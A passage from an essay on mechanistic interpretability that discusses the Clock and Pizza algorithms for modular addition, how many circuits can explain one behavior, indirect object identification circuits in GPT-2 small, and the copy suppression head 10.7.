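The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the center, which shrinks as the two numbers move apart on the circle. The second is the Clock score. This algorithm needs averages and absolute values but doesn't need to multiply one input by the other, so an MLP can do most of the computation.

### Same answers, different scores

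The table applies both formulas to four sums that equal 2 on the 12-hour clock. Among the wrong answers, 1 and 3 always tie for the highest score.

| Sum | Clock: score of 2 | Clock: best wrong score | Pizza: score of 2 | Pizza: best wrong score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 8 + 6 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 9 + 5 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 10 + 4 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 |

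In the first three rows, both algorithms give the right answer, but the Pizza score for that answer falls by half while the Clock scores stay the same. In the last row, the two numbers are exactly opposite each other, so their midpoint is the center of the circle and the Pizza algorithm can't tell any of the answers apart.

The trained networks avoid this failure because 59 is odd, so no two numbers are exactly opposite, and because they use several circles with different values of $k$. One Pizza network relied mainly on circles with $k$ = 17, 3 and 44. Two numbers that differ by 10 are nearly opposite on the $k$ = 3 circle, where the first factor in the formula is 0.03, but on the $k$ = 17 circle that factor is 0.93. This network got 32.8 percent of the sums right with one circle left in place, 91.4 percent with three, and 100 percent with the whole network intact.

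Zhong and colleagues found the Pizza pattern in a transformer whose attention weights they had fixed, so that it could not use attention to multiply. After they isolated a single circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula about 75 percent. A standard transformer behaved more like a Clock, but its isolated scores varied with $a + b$, which the Clock formula does not predict. The researchers suspect that the last step of the algorithm is imprecise.

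They also proposed two measures for sorting networks automatically:

- *Distance irrelevance* indicates how little the right answer's score depends on the difference between the two numbers. It was 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock network.
- *Gradient symmetricity* indicates whether small changes to the two input vectors affect a score in the same way. It was 99 percent for the Pizza network and 33 percent for the Clock network.

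Networks switched from Pizza to Clock as Zhong and colleagues let them use more attention. But these aren't the only solutions. Of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly, only 34 percent placed the numbers on circles.

### What the description lists

If a researcher characterizes the behavior only as giving the right answer to every sum, then the Clock and Pizza networks produce the same behavior by two mechanisms. A mechanist can't reply that the networks might differ on an untested input, because the researcher can test all 3,481 inputs.

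Suppose instead that the characterization also covers how the right answer's score varies with the inputs. The networks then differ in a feature that the characterization includes, so there may be two behaviors. The researcher may make this choice just by picking a metric, because the two networks have the same accuracy but different logit differences. In the table, the right answer scores 0.13 higher than the best wrong answer in every Clock row, while in the Pizza rows this difference shrinks from 0.13 to zero.

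The number of mechanisms is the same whether the behavior is characterized by the top answer or by the scores, so it can't settle whether there is one behavior or two. Craver's early rule, that a phenomenon must be split if its realizers are dissociable, would require a split even for someone who only reads the top answer. Someone who treats the scores as a measure of confidence has a better reason to split, because the Pizza scores drop for some sums and not for others.

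A characterization can also be too fine. Two Clock networks that start from different random weights will almost never produce identical scores, so a researcher who defined the behavior by its exact scores would have a separate behavior for every network. She needs to allow for some differences in scores, and it is reasonable to look for the dependence on $a - b$ because it is systematic.

Zhong and colleagues define the "Pizza" algorithm by its pattern of scores rather than by its circuit, which complicates the case. They prove that a class of symmetric functions must contain the factor $\cos((x-y)/2)$, where $x$ and $y$ are the angles of the two numbers, so different circuits can produce the same pattern. Researchers can measure distance irrelevance from a network's logits alone, so if they wanted to split the behavior, they would already have behavioral evidence for it, as they did for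 in-context learning. They would have less evidence that all "Pizza" networks share a mechanism.

### Are there really two algorithms?

Two papers from 2025 dispute that there are two mechanisms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that Clock and Pizza are two ways to carry out one more abstract algorithm. The algorithm is based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In a trained network, each group of neurons narrows the answer down to numbers that are close together on one circle. Groups with different circles rule out different numbers, and together they leave one answer.

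McCracken and colleagues compare this to two programmers writing the same standard search procedure, one with a linked list and the other with a queue. By this comparison, Zhong and colleagues can also be right, because there can be two algorithms at the level of how a network combines angles and one at the level of how it combines circles. As with the two heads that supply capitals, the number of mechanisms depends on how abstractly the researcher describes the parts.

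Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make a stronger claim. They argue that the Clock does not occur naturally in trained networks, and that both kinds of transformer use equivalent internal representations. Their argument starts from an approximation that holds well for first-layer neurons, in which each neuron's input is one wave in $a$ plus one wave in $b$:

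$$N(a,b) = \cos(wa + \phi^L) + \cos(wb + \phi^R)$$

The shifts $\phi^L$ and $\phi^R$ determine where each wave peaks. The researchers prove that if the two shifts match, the neurons that share a circle jointly represent the inputs as points on a flat disc, as in the Pizza algorithm. If the shifts are independent, the points form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The Clock representation can't arise in either case.

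To see which case holds, they trained 703 networks of each of several types and recorded which pair of numbers activated each neuron most. If the shifts match, the two numbers should be equal. They largely were, both in transformers with fixed attention, the supposed Pizzas, and in those with ordinary attention, the supposed Clocks. The two types were 0.03 apart on a statistical measure of distance between distributions, and both were at least 0.17 from a network that received the two numbers side by side, without adding their vectors. Zhong and colleagues' published Pizza and Clock networks both formed discs too.

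This is good evidence that the first layers are alike, but weaker evidence that the networks as a whole are equivalent. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated the two measures from 2023 and report that neither always separates the two types, which is a fair criticism of using them as a test. But the types differed by 0.77 in average gradient symmetricity, a difference the researchers label "extremely strong" in their own table, and by 0.21 in distance irrelevance. They nevertheless conclude that the two types are very close on every measure. They also report that a few neurons in the networks with ordinary attention respond to $a + b$ directly, as a Clock would need, which they attribute to attention acting as a weak form of multiplication.

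Their comparison also groups networks by architecture, whereas Zhong and colleagues sorted them by measured patterns. If ordinary attention leads to a Clock in some training runs and something closer to a Pizza in others, the two architectures will overlap even though there are two algorithms. Zhong and colleagues also suggested that some networks might be hybrids. The 2025 claim seems to have no published reply so far, so the number of algorithms remains open.

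Researchers first described one algorithm for modular addition, then two, and now possibly one again. Someone who defined a separate behavior for each algorithm would have split modular addition into two behaviors in 2023 and merged them in 2025, even though no network's answers had changed.

### Many circuits in one network

Researchers can also find two circuits because more than one circuit can pass their tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call this a problem of identifiability. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions together allow only one value for it. They asked whether the usual standards for a mechanistic explanation likewise allow only one explanation of a network's behavior.

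They trained networks so small that they could list every possible circuit. Their main example computes XOR, a logical operation that outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each. They searched it in two ways:

1. They ran every subnetwork on its own and kept those that always gave the right output. There were 85. For each one, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activity. On average, a circuit had 535.8 valid readings, for a total of 45,543.
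2. They took two candidate algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network that might carry them out. They tested each place by patching, and accepted it only if every intervention had the effect that the algorithm predicted. They found 159 such placements, including some for each algorithm.

XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so the 85 circuits can't represent 85 different behaviors. They are also poor grounds for concluding that the network has 85 mechanisms, because it has one set of weights and uses all of them every time it runs. The first search tests whether a part gives the right answers after everything else is removed, and a part can pass even if the full network mostly relies on other parts. A researcher who found two of the 85 circuits would have learned something about her test, but not that the network computes XOR in two ways.

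As the networks' hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different account. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

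Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models are very different from these toy networks. As a partial check, they trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They also consider accepting several explanations as long as each helps people predict and control the network. That seems reasonable for many purposes, but it means that finding another circuit is not enough reason to split a behavior.

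### Evidence from language models

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found a similar problem in language models. They had five Pythia models copy sequences of tokens and varied only how common the tokens were. For each model, they ran an automated circuit search three times on each of four frequency ranges and on a mixed sample, producing 75 circuits in total. The circuits for rare tokens were larger than the others and contained different connections. A researcher could easily have concluded that the models copy rare and common tokens by different mechanisms.

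But connections that the search had selected only for rare tokens also improved copying of common ones, and those selected only for common tokens improved copying of rare ones. In every model except the smallest, the connections found in the circuits for most frequency ranges recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches on the same range produced different circuits. The search removes connections one at a time, and when two do the same job, a small difference in the prompts can determine which one remains. The study could have missed very small differences, and it did not examine individual token positions or features inside components.

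Other studies suggest that circuits aren't always interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven defensible choices in the analysis and reports that the resulting circuits do not function alike. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternative circuits are common when a model is unsure of its answer and less common when it is confident.

Differences between separately trained models can also be real. *Same behavior, different mechanism* tested IOI in GPT-2 small and in five models with the same design but different random seeds. All six were at least 98.9 percent accurate. No pair of heads was enough to carry the answer in GPT-2 small, while exactly one pair was enough in each of the others. The search covered every pair, so an incomplete search can't explain the difference. The models probably do have different mechanisms, but their behavior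 can still be described in the same way.

### Checks before splitting

A researcher who has found two circuits can run the following five checks before dividing the behavior. The first four test whether there are two mechanisms, and the fifth examines the behavior.

1. Repeat the search on the same prompts. If two runs differ as much as the two circuits do, the difference between the circuits may be noise. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend keeping only the connections that most runs select.
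2. Change the ablation method and the size of the parts. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, replacing activity with zeros and replacing it with activity from other inputs gave completely different verdicts on the same neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits built from whole heads and MLPs stay much the same from one example of a task to the next but are not specific to the task, while circuits built from single neurons are specific but vary between examples.
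3. Test each circuit on the other circuit's prompts. This also applies to IOI, where researchers have found different circuits for different prompts. Only the selected connections should stay active. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of the selected parts, accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points, which hid the differences between circuits.
4. Run the same tests on a network that is known to use two mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the tests detected the difference. Without such a control, a negative result could just mean that the tests are too weak.
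5. Compare the full model's outputs. For modular addition, the researcher has to decide whether the size of the scores matters before she measures distance irrelevance.

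## Correcting the conditions of a behavior: indirect object identification

"Indirect object identification" is the name of a grammatical task, but the algorithm that Wang and colleagues proposed for it uses no grammar, only repetition. If we read the task's name and the algorithm as claims about which name GPT-2 small will prefer, they become rival characterizations of the behavior:

- *Role:* the model prefers the name that is not the subject of the last clause.
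- *Repetition:* the model prefers a name that occurs once to a name that occurs more often.

These descriptions fit the original templates equally well, so researchers need other prompts to distinguish them. The simplest way to write one is to take "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and mention Mary again before the last clause. John is still the subject of that clause, but both names now occur twice.

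### Repeating the right name

Wang and colleagues had already tried this on the full model, which assigned "John" the higher probability on 23.4 percent of the prompts, but they did not run their circuit on those prompts.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran both the model and the 2022 circuit on 200 prompts of each kind. Their DoubleIO prompts insert a sentence such as "Mary was happy" before the last clause, and their TripleIO prompts add another, such as "Mary sat on a bench". ("IO" stands for the indirect object, here Mary.)

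| Prompts | Role predicts | Repetition predicts | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Mary | Mary | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| DoubleIO | Mary | No preference | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| TripleIO | Mary | John | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The algorithm as written would discard both names on a TripleIO prompt. Nainani and colleagues assumed it would discard only the more frequent one, leaving "John".

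Neither description fits the full model. On DoubleIO prompts, a logit difference of 2.118 makes "Mary" about 8 times as probable as "John", and on TripleIO prompts, a difference of 1.227 makes it 3.4 times as probable. If the model only tracked repetition, its preference for "Mary" would vanish on DoubleIO prompts and reverse on TripleIO prompts. "Mary" was about 33 times as probable on the original prompts, so two more mentions of Mary cut that ratio by about 90 percent. If the model only tracked grammatical roles, the extra mentions would make no difference, because John remains the subject throughout.

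The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 1.23 after adding one sentence about Mary, while Nainani and colleagues measured 2.118, so the choice of templates or the wording of the added sentence evidently matters. Nainani and colleagues also write that the model predicts "Mary" over "John" about 89 percent of the time on DoubleIO prompts. They seem to have calculated this figure by converting their mean logit difference into a probability, not by counting prompts, so it doesn't contradict the 23.4 percent error rate from 2022.

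Other prompts would separate the descriptions more sharply. "Mary went to the store. Mary was happy. John gave a drink to" mentions Mary twice and John once, so the model should predict "Mary" if it relies on role and "John" if it avoids repeated names. A third possible description is that the model avoids whichever name it read most recently, since John is the last name mentioned in all the prompts above. A researcher could test this with "John, who had come with Mary, gave a drink to", which should favor "John" if the third description is right.

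### S2 Hacking

The circuit's results are stranger than the model's. The circuit is supposed to discard repeated names, so it should have no answer on DoubleIO prompts, but it strongly prefers "Mary" on all three kinds of prompt. On TripleIO prompts, its preference is more than 2.5 times the model's. Nainani and colleagues traced this to how researchers test circuits and called the effect S2 Hacking, after "S2", the usual label for the second mention of the subject.

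The 2022 circuit consists of heads at particular token positions. It includes the heads that detect a repeated name only at the second "John", because the original prompts repeat no other name. When researchers run the circuit alone, averages replace everything outside it. On a DoubleIO prompt, this has the following effects:

1. In the full model, duplicate token head 3.0 responds about equally to the repetition of "Mary" and the repetition of "John".
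2. In the circuit, the averages overwrite the information from the second "Mary". The head now responds mostly to the repetition of "John".
3. Induction heads 5.5 and 5.9 also treat the two names about equally in the full model, but favor the repetition of "John" in the circuit.
4. S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the second "Mary" and the second "John" in the full model. In the circuit, it gives "John" more than twice as much attention as "Mary".
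5. S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from the name they attend to, so the name movers copy "Mary".

The knockout removes the information that Mary's name was repeated, which was the only thing that made the prompt hard. The circuit still discards the repeated name, but now there is only one for it to detect, so its high score isn't evidence that GPT-2 small has a mechanism for solving these prompts. Nainani and colleagues describe S2 Hacking as a byproduct of the knockout procedure and point out that the full model, which receives information about both repetitions, scores much lower. The artifact can't appear on the original prompts because they contain no second "Mary" to overwrite.

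Comparing the circuit with the model did reveal, though, that S-inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend mostly to the second "John" even when nothing is ablated. This may be why the model still usually prefers "Mary".

### The same heads with more inputs

Nainani and colleagues next looked for circuits that would fit the new prompts. For DoubleIO, they restored the connections from the second "Mary" to the three duplicate token heads and the two previous token heads, adding 10 edges to the original 110. For TripleIO, they added another 10 from the third "Mary". They also repeated the 2022 study's path patching across the whole model and found that the same heads mattered. Both new circuits contain exactly the original 26 heads.

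The restored connections work against the right answer, "Mary". At the second "John", the early heads help the S-inhibition heads suppress "John", but at the second "Mary", the same early heads lead them to suppress "Mary". Nainani and colleagues call the S-inhibition heads "inhibition heads" because they can inhibit either name. This changes the heads' label, but what they do may be the same as before.

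The new circuits have logit differences of 1.621 on DoubleIO prompts and 0.974 on TripleIO prompts, or 77 and 79 percent of the model's. Whether this is an improvement is hard to judge from the ratios, because the 2022 circuit scored too high and the new ones score too low. Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, propose a measure that penalizes both errors equally:

$$\text{NDF} = 1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{M - C}{M - B}\right|,\ 1\right)$$

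Here $M$ is the full model's score on a prompt, $C$ is the circuit's score, and $B$ is the model's score on a version of the prompt without the key information. The measure is 1 for a perfect circuit. It is meant for single prompts, but we can apply it to the averages above as a rough check, taking $B$ as zero. On TripleIO prompts, the measure is 0 for the 2022 circuit and 0.79 for the new one. On DoubleIO prompts, it rises only from 0.71 to 0.77, because the old circuit overshot the model by 0.60 and the new one falls short by 0.50. The ten extra edges make the DoubleIO circuit more realistic but only slightly more accurate.

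Nainani and colleagues conclude that the 2022 circuit generalizes surprisingly well. This is a fair description of the heads, which the model reuses on every kind of prompt they tried, but it overstates how well the three-step algorithm generalizes, because the algorithm has no rule for choosing between two repeated names. They found what may be part of such a rule. On DoubleIO prompts, both the model and the new circuit do better if Mary comes before John in the opening clause. Previous token head 2.2 attends mainly to whichever name comes first, and they suggest that this helps determine which name the model suppresses. They leave a full explanation to later work.

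### One circuit per prompt

Name order also matters on the original prompts. Researchers call a prompt ABBA if the correct name comes first in the opening clause, as in "Mary and John ... John ... Mary", and BABA if it comes second. The 2022 study combined both orders in one circuit. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) instead traced a separate circuit for every prompt.

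Their method, ACC++, needs a single run of the model and no contrasting prompts. It starts from the components that directly affect the right name's logit and looks for the cause of each head's attention. Before a head converts its scores into weights, its score for attending from position $d$ to position $s$ is

$$A'_{ds} = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_d \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot x_s)$$

where $x_d$ and $x_s$ are the vectors at the two positions, and $\sigma_k$, $u_k$ and $v_k$ come from the head's learned weights. Each $k$ is a channel through which information at one position can match information at the other. The method treats every pairing of an earlier component with a channel as a candidate signal. It ranks the candidates by their influence on the attention weight and removes them in that order until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals count as the cause of the attention, and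 the method then examines the heads that sent them in the same way.

The researchers wrote 3,000 prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders, and traced those that the model completed correctly. They measured the distance between two circuits, treated as sets of signals $S_1$ and $S_2$, as

$$d = 1 - \frac{|S_1 \cap S_2|}{|S_1 \cup S_2|}$$

If two circuits have 150 signals each and share 100 of them, they have 200 distinct signals between them, so $d = 0.5$. Grouped by distance, GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two groups, one for ABBA prompts and one for BABA, and wording made little difference. Pythia-160M's circuits formed many smaller groups that followed the wording. Gemma-2 2B's circuits did not divide cleanly by either ABBA/BABA order or wording.

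To find what separated the two groups in GPT-2 small, Franco and colleagues compared the most typical circuit from each. Name mover head 9.9 is in both circuits but receives different signals. The typical BABA prompt was "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". On this prompt, four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that an automated procedure described as "second item in a parallel pair". S-inhibition head 8.6 puts a matching signal at the final "to", and the match makes head 9.9 attend to "Kelly".

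In the ABBA prompt "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the correct name, Justin, comes first, so it can't be the second item. Head 9.9 instead relies on more general signals about sentence structure, such as one for words that repeat or mirror an earlier element.

This fits the 2022 finding that the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers more by position than by name. It also suggests that the word "inhibition" may be incomplete, because on the BABA prompt head 8.6 seems to direct attention toward the second name as much as away from the first, though the two are hard to tell apart with only two names. The signal isn't specific to people or gifts either. The text that activated it most strongly was mostly code and formulas, where it marked things like the second of several numbered variables.

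In Pythia-160M, the circuits can differ for reasons that have even less to do with giving. One template has the two people "working at" a place and another has them "commuting to" it, which adds another "to" to the sentence. The two circuits are very similar, except that the traces for the second template show an extra use of head 4.5 at the final "to". Franco and colleagues think this head helps the model identify which "to" introduces the recipient.

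Franco and colleagues acknowledge that they set the attention threshold with a rule of thumb and that their method doesn't trace what caused an MLP to send a signal. They also call the descriptions of the signals only suggestive, since a language model judged them. A description passed if the judge matched it more often to text that activated the signal than to random text. By this test, 63 percent of the signals in GPT-2 small were interpretable, compared with 50 percent in Pythia-160M and 31 percent in Gemma-2 2B.

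The explanation of head 9.9 also rests on one typical prompt from each group, so it may not hold for every prompt. The groups separated most clearly when the researchers compared circuits by their individual signals, and less clearly when they compared them only by which heads and MLPs took part.

### One behavior, two, or a researchers' grouping

If the two groups in GPT-2 small meant that IOI was two behaviors, one for each name order, the same reasoning would divide Pythia-160M's behavior by wording. In mGPT, a multilingual model, Franco and colleagues found that circuits grouped first by name order and then by language, so ABBA prompts in Spanish and in French would become separate behaviors. Each model would then have its own list of behaviors, and researchers could no longer ask whether two models do the same thing by different means.

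On Colaço's view, researchers should look for a difference in the outputs before splitting the behavior. The traced prompts can't show a difference in accuracy, because Franco and colleagues selected only prompts that the model completed correctly. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues measured accuracy separately for the two orders in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025). GPT-2 small was right on 92.5 percent of ABBA prompts and 87.1 percent of BABA prompts. For Llama-3-8B, a much larger model, the figures were 71.7 and 73.4 percent. All four figures are well below the 99.3 percent from 2022, presumably because the 2025 paper used a stricter scoring rule.

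So name order does affect GPT-2 small's output, in the same direction as on DoubleIO prompts. But a gap of about five percentage points is hardly enough to justify splitting the phenomenon in two. Name order fits Craver's category of modulating conditions. A split would be more useful if the two orders also differed in other ways, such as the kinds of errors the model makes or how much a repeated name impairs its performance. Researchers could check both using only prompts and outputs.

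IOI is probably a behavior of the model and not just a set of prompts that researchers put together, although Wang and colleagues did write the templates themselves and used a grammatical idea to decide what belonged. An arbitrary collection of prompts would not be expected to depend on the same 26 heads, or to keep doing so when researchers add sentences. The original description also predicts the model's preference on 99.3 percent of the original prompts, so it is worth keeping for those prompts. The mistake was to assume that grammar alone determines when the behavior occurs.

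It therefore seems best to keep one behavior and correct its conditions:

| Part of the characterization | Corrected entry for GPT-2 small |
|---|---|
| Feature | The name that is not the subject of the last clause gets a higher logit than the subject's name |
| Precipitating conditions | An opening clause introduces two people, and one of them returns as the subject of the last clause |
| Modulating conditions | Repeating the other name weakens the preference; putting the other name first strengthens it |
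| Inhibiting conditions | None known that reverses the average preference, but it failed on 23.4 percent of the 2022 prompts with both names repeated |
| Still to test | Prompts that mention the subject only once, or in which the subject is not the most recent name |

This is recharacterization in the strict sense, and all the evidence for it comes from the full model's outputs. Researchers got the idea of repeating Mary's name from the circuit, but the circuit's own scores on the new prompts were misleading.

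A researcher could instead limit the conditions to prompts that mention Mary once. Both original descriptions would still hold, and the circuit's faithfulness would stay at 0.895, but the researcher would have chosen the prompts after learning where the circuit fails. The corrected entry is more useful because it also covers the prompts on which the preference is weak.

### Task, template or prompt

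Researchers who treat IOI as one behavior still have to decide how many prompts a single circuit should cover. They can look for one circuit for the whole task, one for each template, or one for each prompt.

Automated searches usually produce a circuit for the whole task. They score each edge in the model by its effect on the answer and add up the scores across token positions and prompts. Haklay and colleagues identify two problems with adding across positions. An edge that helps at one position and hurts at another can score near zero, so the search misses it. An edge with small effects at many positions can also outrank one that is crucial at a single position.

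To measure the effect of canceling scores, they ranked the edges of GPT-2 small on IOI twice, once with scores from different positions allowed to cancel and once without. The top 1 percent of edges differed by 17.1 percent between the two rankings, compared with only 3.9 percent between rankings made the same way from different samples of prompts. DoubleIO prompts seem especially prone to cancellation, since the same early heads have opposite effects at the second "John" and the second "Mary".

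Their solution is to score each edge separately at each position. Prompts have different lengths, however, so the tenth token may be a name in one prompt and a verb in another. They therefore divide each prompt into labeled spans, such as "right name", "first mention of the subject" and "action", and call the list of spans a schema. The score of an edge $e$ between two spans is

$$g(e) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D}\ \sum_{e' \in f_x(e)} g_x(e')$$

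where $D$ is the set of prompts, $f_x(e)$ contains the edges between individual tokens of prompt $x$ that fall within those spans, and $g_x(e')$ is the score of one such edge. In other words, the researchers add up the scores within a pair of spans and then average over prompts. The resulting circuits matched the model's top answer with far fewer edges than circuits that ignored position.

A schema requires the same spans in the same order in every prompt. ABBA and BABA prompts put the two names in opposite orders, so Haklay and colleagues treated them as two separate datasets. Placing both names in one span would have kept the prompts together, but it would have mixed the signals from the right name with those from the wrong one. The method required this split; it was not a finding about the model. The split happens to match the two groups that Franco and colleagues later found in GPT-2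 small, but it would separate prompts that belong to the same group in Pythia-160M. DoubleIO prompts would need further schemas because they contain an extra sentence.

There is also no standard for a good schema. For Llama-3-8B, schemas written by another language model led to slightly more faithful circuits than the researchers' own, which were based on earlier work on GPT-2 small. Haklay and colleagues take this as a reason to tailor schemas to both the task and the model. But a template-level circuit then depends on how the researcher divides the prompt as well as on which prompts she chooses.

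Wu and Barez look for a circuit for a single prompt, which they call a query circuit. Finding one was harder than finding a circuit for the whole task. When limited to 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, circuits found from single IOI prompts recovered, on average, less than half of the model's performance on those prompts. A circuit found from the whole dataset recovered about 65 percent of the model's performance overall. They attribute the difference partly to noise. An edge can get a high score by chance on a single prompt, and averaging over many prompts makes this less likely.

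To find better query circuits, Wu and Barez scored the edges on ten prompts, the original and nine paraphrases, and built a circuit from each set of scores. They then tested all ten circuits on the original prompt and kept the most faithful one. This worked much better than using the original prompt alone, and better than averaging the ten sets of scores. But selecting the best of ten favors lucky results. To check whether the circuits had anything in common, they compared seven 500-edge circuits, including the task-level circuit, for one randomly chosen prompt. All seven shared 66 edges. In a broader comparison, 30 to 50 percent of the edges in query circuits also appeared in the task-level circuit.

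The remaining differences are hard to interpret because some may reflect how the model treats a particular prompt, while others may exist only because several circuits can pass the same test. The groups that Franco and colleagues found are better evidence of real differences because they correspond to name order or wording, neither of which the method used to trace the circuits.

Researchers who use query circuits still have to choose a task. For IOI, the nine "paraphrases" were other prompts from the IOI dataset, with different names and objects. Wu and Barez had to decide which prompts belong together before they could find a circuit for one of them. In Bogen and Woodward's terms, a query circuit explains a datum, not a phenomenon. It can explain why the model answered "Kelly" on this occasion, but to explain a tendency, researchers also have to show that the circuit works for other prompts.

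| One circuit for each | What it can explain | Generality it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Task | What the prompts have in common, on average | Differences between positions and templates; the average may fit no single prompt well |
| Template | What happens at each position in one sentence pattern | Other name orders, and any prompt with different spans |
| Prompt | One particular answer | Any claim about other prompts, until researchers test the circuit on them |

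The choice should depend on what the researcher wants to know. The corrected description of IOI is about the task, so she can test it on new names, objects and sentences without deciding how many circuits perform the task. Template-level circuits are better for studying name order, as long as she compares the two orders afterward instead of assuming they are separate behaviors. Prompt-level circuits are most useful for explaining failures, such as the 23.4 percent of prompts on which repeating Mary's name led the model to prefer "John". Franco and colleagues traced only correct completions, so tracing these failures would be a natural next step.

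## Redescribing a component beyond its original task: copy suppression

Two heads in the IOI circuit, 10.7 and 11.10, attend to the correct answer, "Mary", as the name movers do, but lower its logit instead of raising it. Wang and colleagues tested them with a reversed version of the copying test used on the name movers. In 98 percent of cases, the attended name was among the five tokens whose logits the heads would lower most, compared with 12 percent for an average head.

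"Interpretability in the Wild" called these heads negative name movers and tentatively explained them as a hedge against confident mistakes. There were some early signs of similar heads in other tasks, but the label came from indirect object identification (IOI). When "Mary" is the right answer to an IOI prompt, it is also a name and the word that other heads are promoting, so a head that responds to any one of these properties would look the same.

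### Head 10.7 in ordinary text

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 on OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of the web pages in GPT-2's training data. They concluded that its main role is to lower predictions that merely repeat an earlier word, and they described the process in three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict a token that already occurs in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
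2. The head attends to the earlier "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

McDougall, Conmy and Rushing report in *All's Fair in Love and Love* that without head 10.7, the model completes the phrase with "love". Head 11.10 also suppresses this completion, but to a lesser extent.

This account also explains why head 10.7 lowers the correct answer's logit in IOI. The name movers predict "Mary", which already appears in the text, so head 10.7 attends to that token and lowers its logit, though not enough to make the model prefer "John". The head would do the same if "Mary" were the wrong answer.

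To estimate how common copy suppression is, McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5 percent of predictions that head 10.7 affected most. They used the logit lens, which converts a vector from the middle of the network into logits as if it were the final one, to read what the model was about to predict. They counted a case as copy suppression if a token from the text was among the ten leading predictions, the two tokens the head attended to most, and the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most. Eighty percent of the sample qualified. The criteria are fairly loose, and the sample leaves out the many predictions on which the head had little effect.

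They also linked copy suppression to heads that Olsson and colleagues had noticed in larger models, which match prefixes like induction heads but lower the logit of the token they attend to. Among heads in several models that showed both effects, those that suppressed copying more strongly in IOI also tended to lower the repeated token's logit more in random sequences. Head 10.7 ranked highest in GPT-2 small on both measures. Random sequences have no grammar and no names, so this is good evidence that the head's behavior isn't specific to IOI.

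### Evidence from weights and ablations

The researchers next used the head's weights to test the description without choosing any prompts. For every token in the vocabulary, they computed how the head would change the logits if it attended only to that token. For 84.7 percent of tokens, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell most. They then computed which token the head would attend to most if the model were predicting a given token. For 95.7 percent of the vocabulary, it was the predicted token itself.

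A head that simply matches identical tokens might also do well on the second test, because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the end. The researchers therefore repeated the test, replacing the vector that represents a prediction with the one that represents a token in the text. The results differed enough for them to rule out simple matching.

Finally, they removed everything the head does except copy suppression. They kept its output only from the 5 percent of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part of that output that lowered the attended token's own logit. If this were all the head does, the model's predictions would stay the same. They measured the share of the head's effect that this explains as

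$$E = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{CS}}}{D_{\text{removed}}}$$

where $D_{\text{CS}}$ is the average change in the model's predictions when only copy suppression remains, and $D_{\text{removed}}$ is the average change when the head's whole direct effect on the output is replaced with its mean. Both use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical probability distributions. The result was 76.9 percent, but the share varies considerably with the test:

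| Test | Share explained |
|---|---|
| Change in predictions, all text | 76.9% |
| Change in predictions, the 1% of cases where removing the head matters most | 88.1% |
| Net change in loss | 82% |
| Absolute change in loss | 45% |
| Change in predictions, with attention recomputed only from the logit direction of each token | 25% |
| The same, with related words included and a fitted correction for every token | 61% |

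The two figures for loss differ because head 10.7 worsens the model's prediction almost as often as it improves it. These effects largely cancel in the net change. The absolute change counts each of them, so it is more relevant to what the head will do on a particular prompt.

The last two rows test the second step more strictly. In the first four tests, the head keeps its real attention weights for the tokens that pass the filter. When the researchers tried to rebuild those weights from the predictions alone, they lost most of the effect. The evidence is therefore good for what the head does to a token once it attends to it, but weaker for which input determines how strongly it attends. *All's Fair in Love and Love* describes the limited understanding of this input as the project's main limitation.

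### Self-repair

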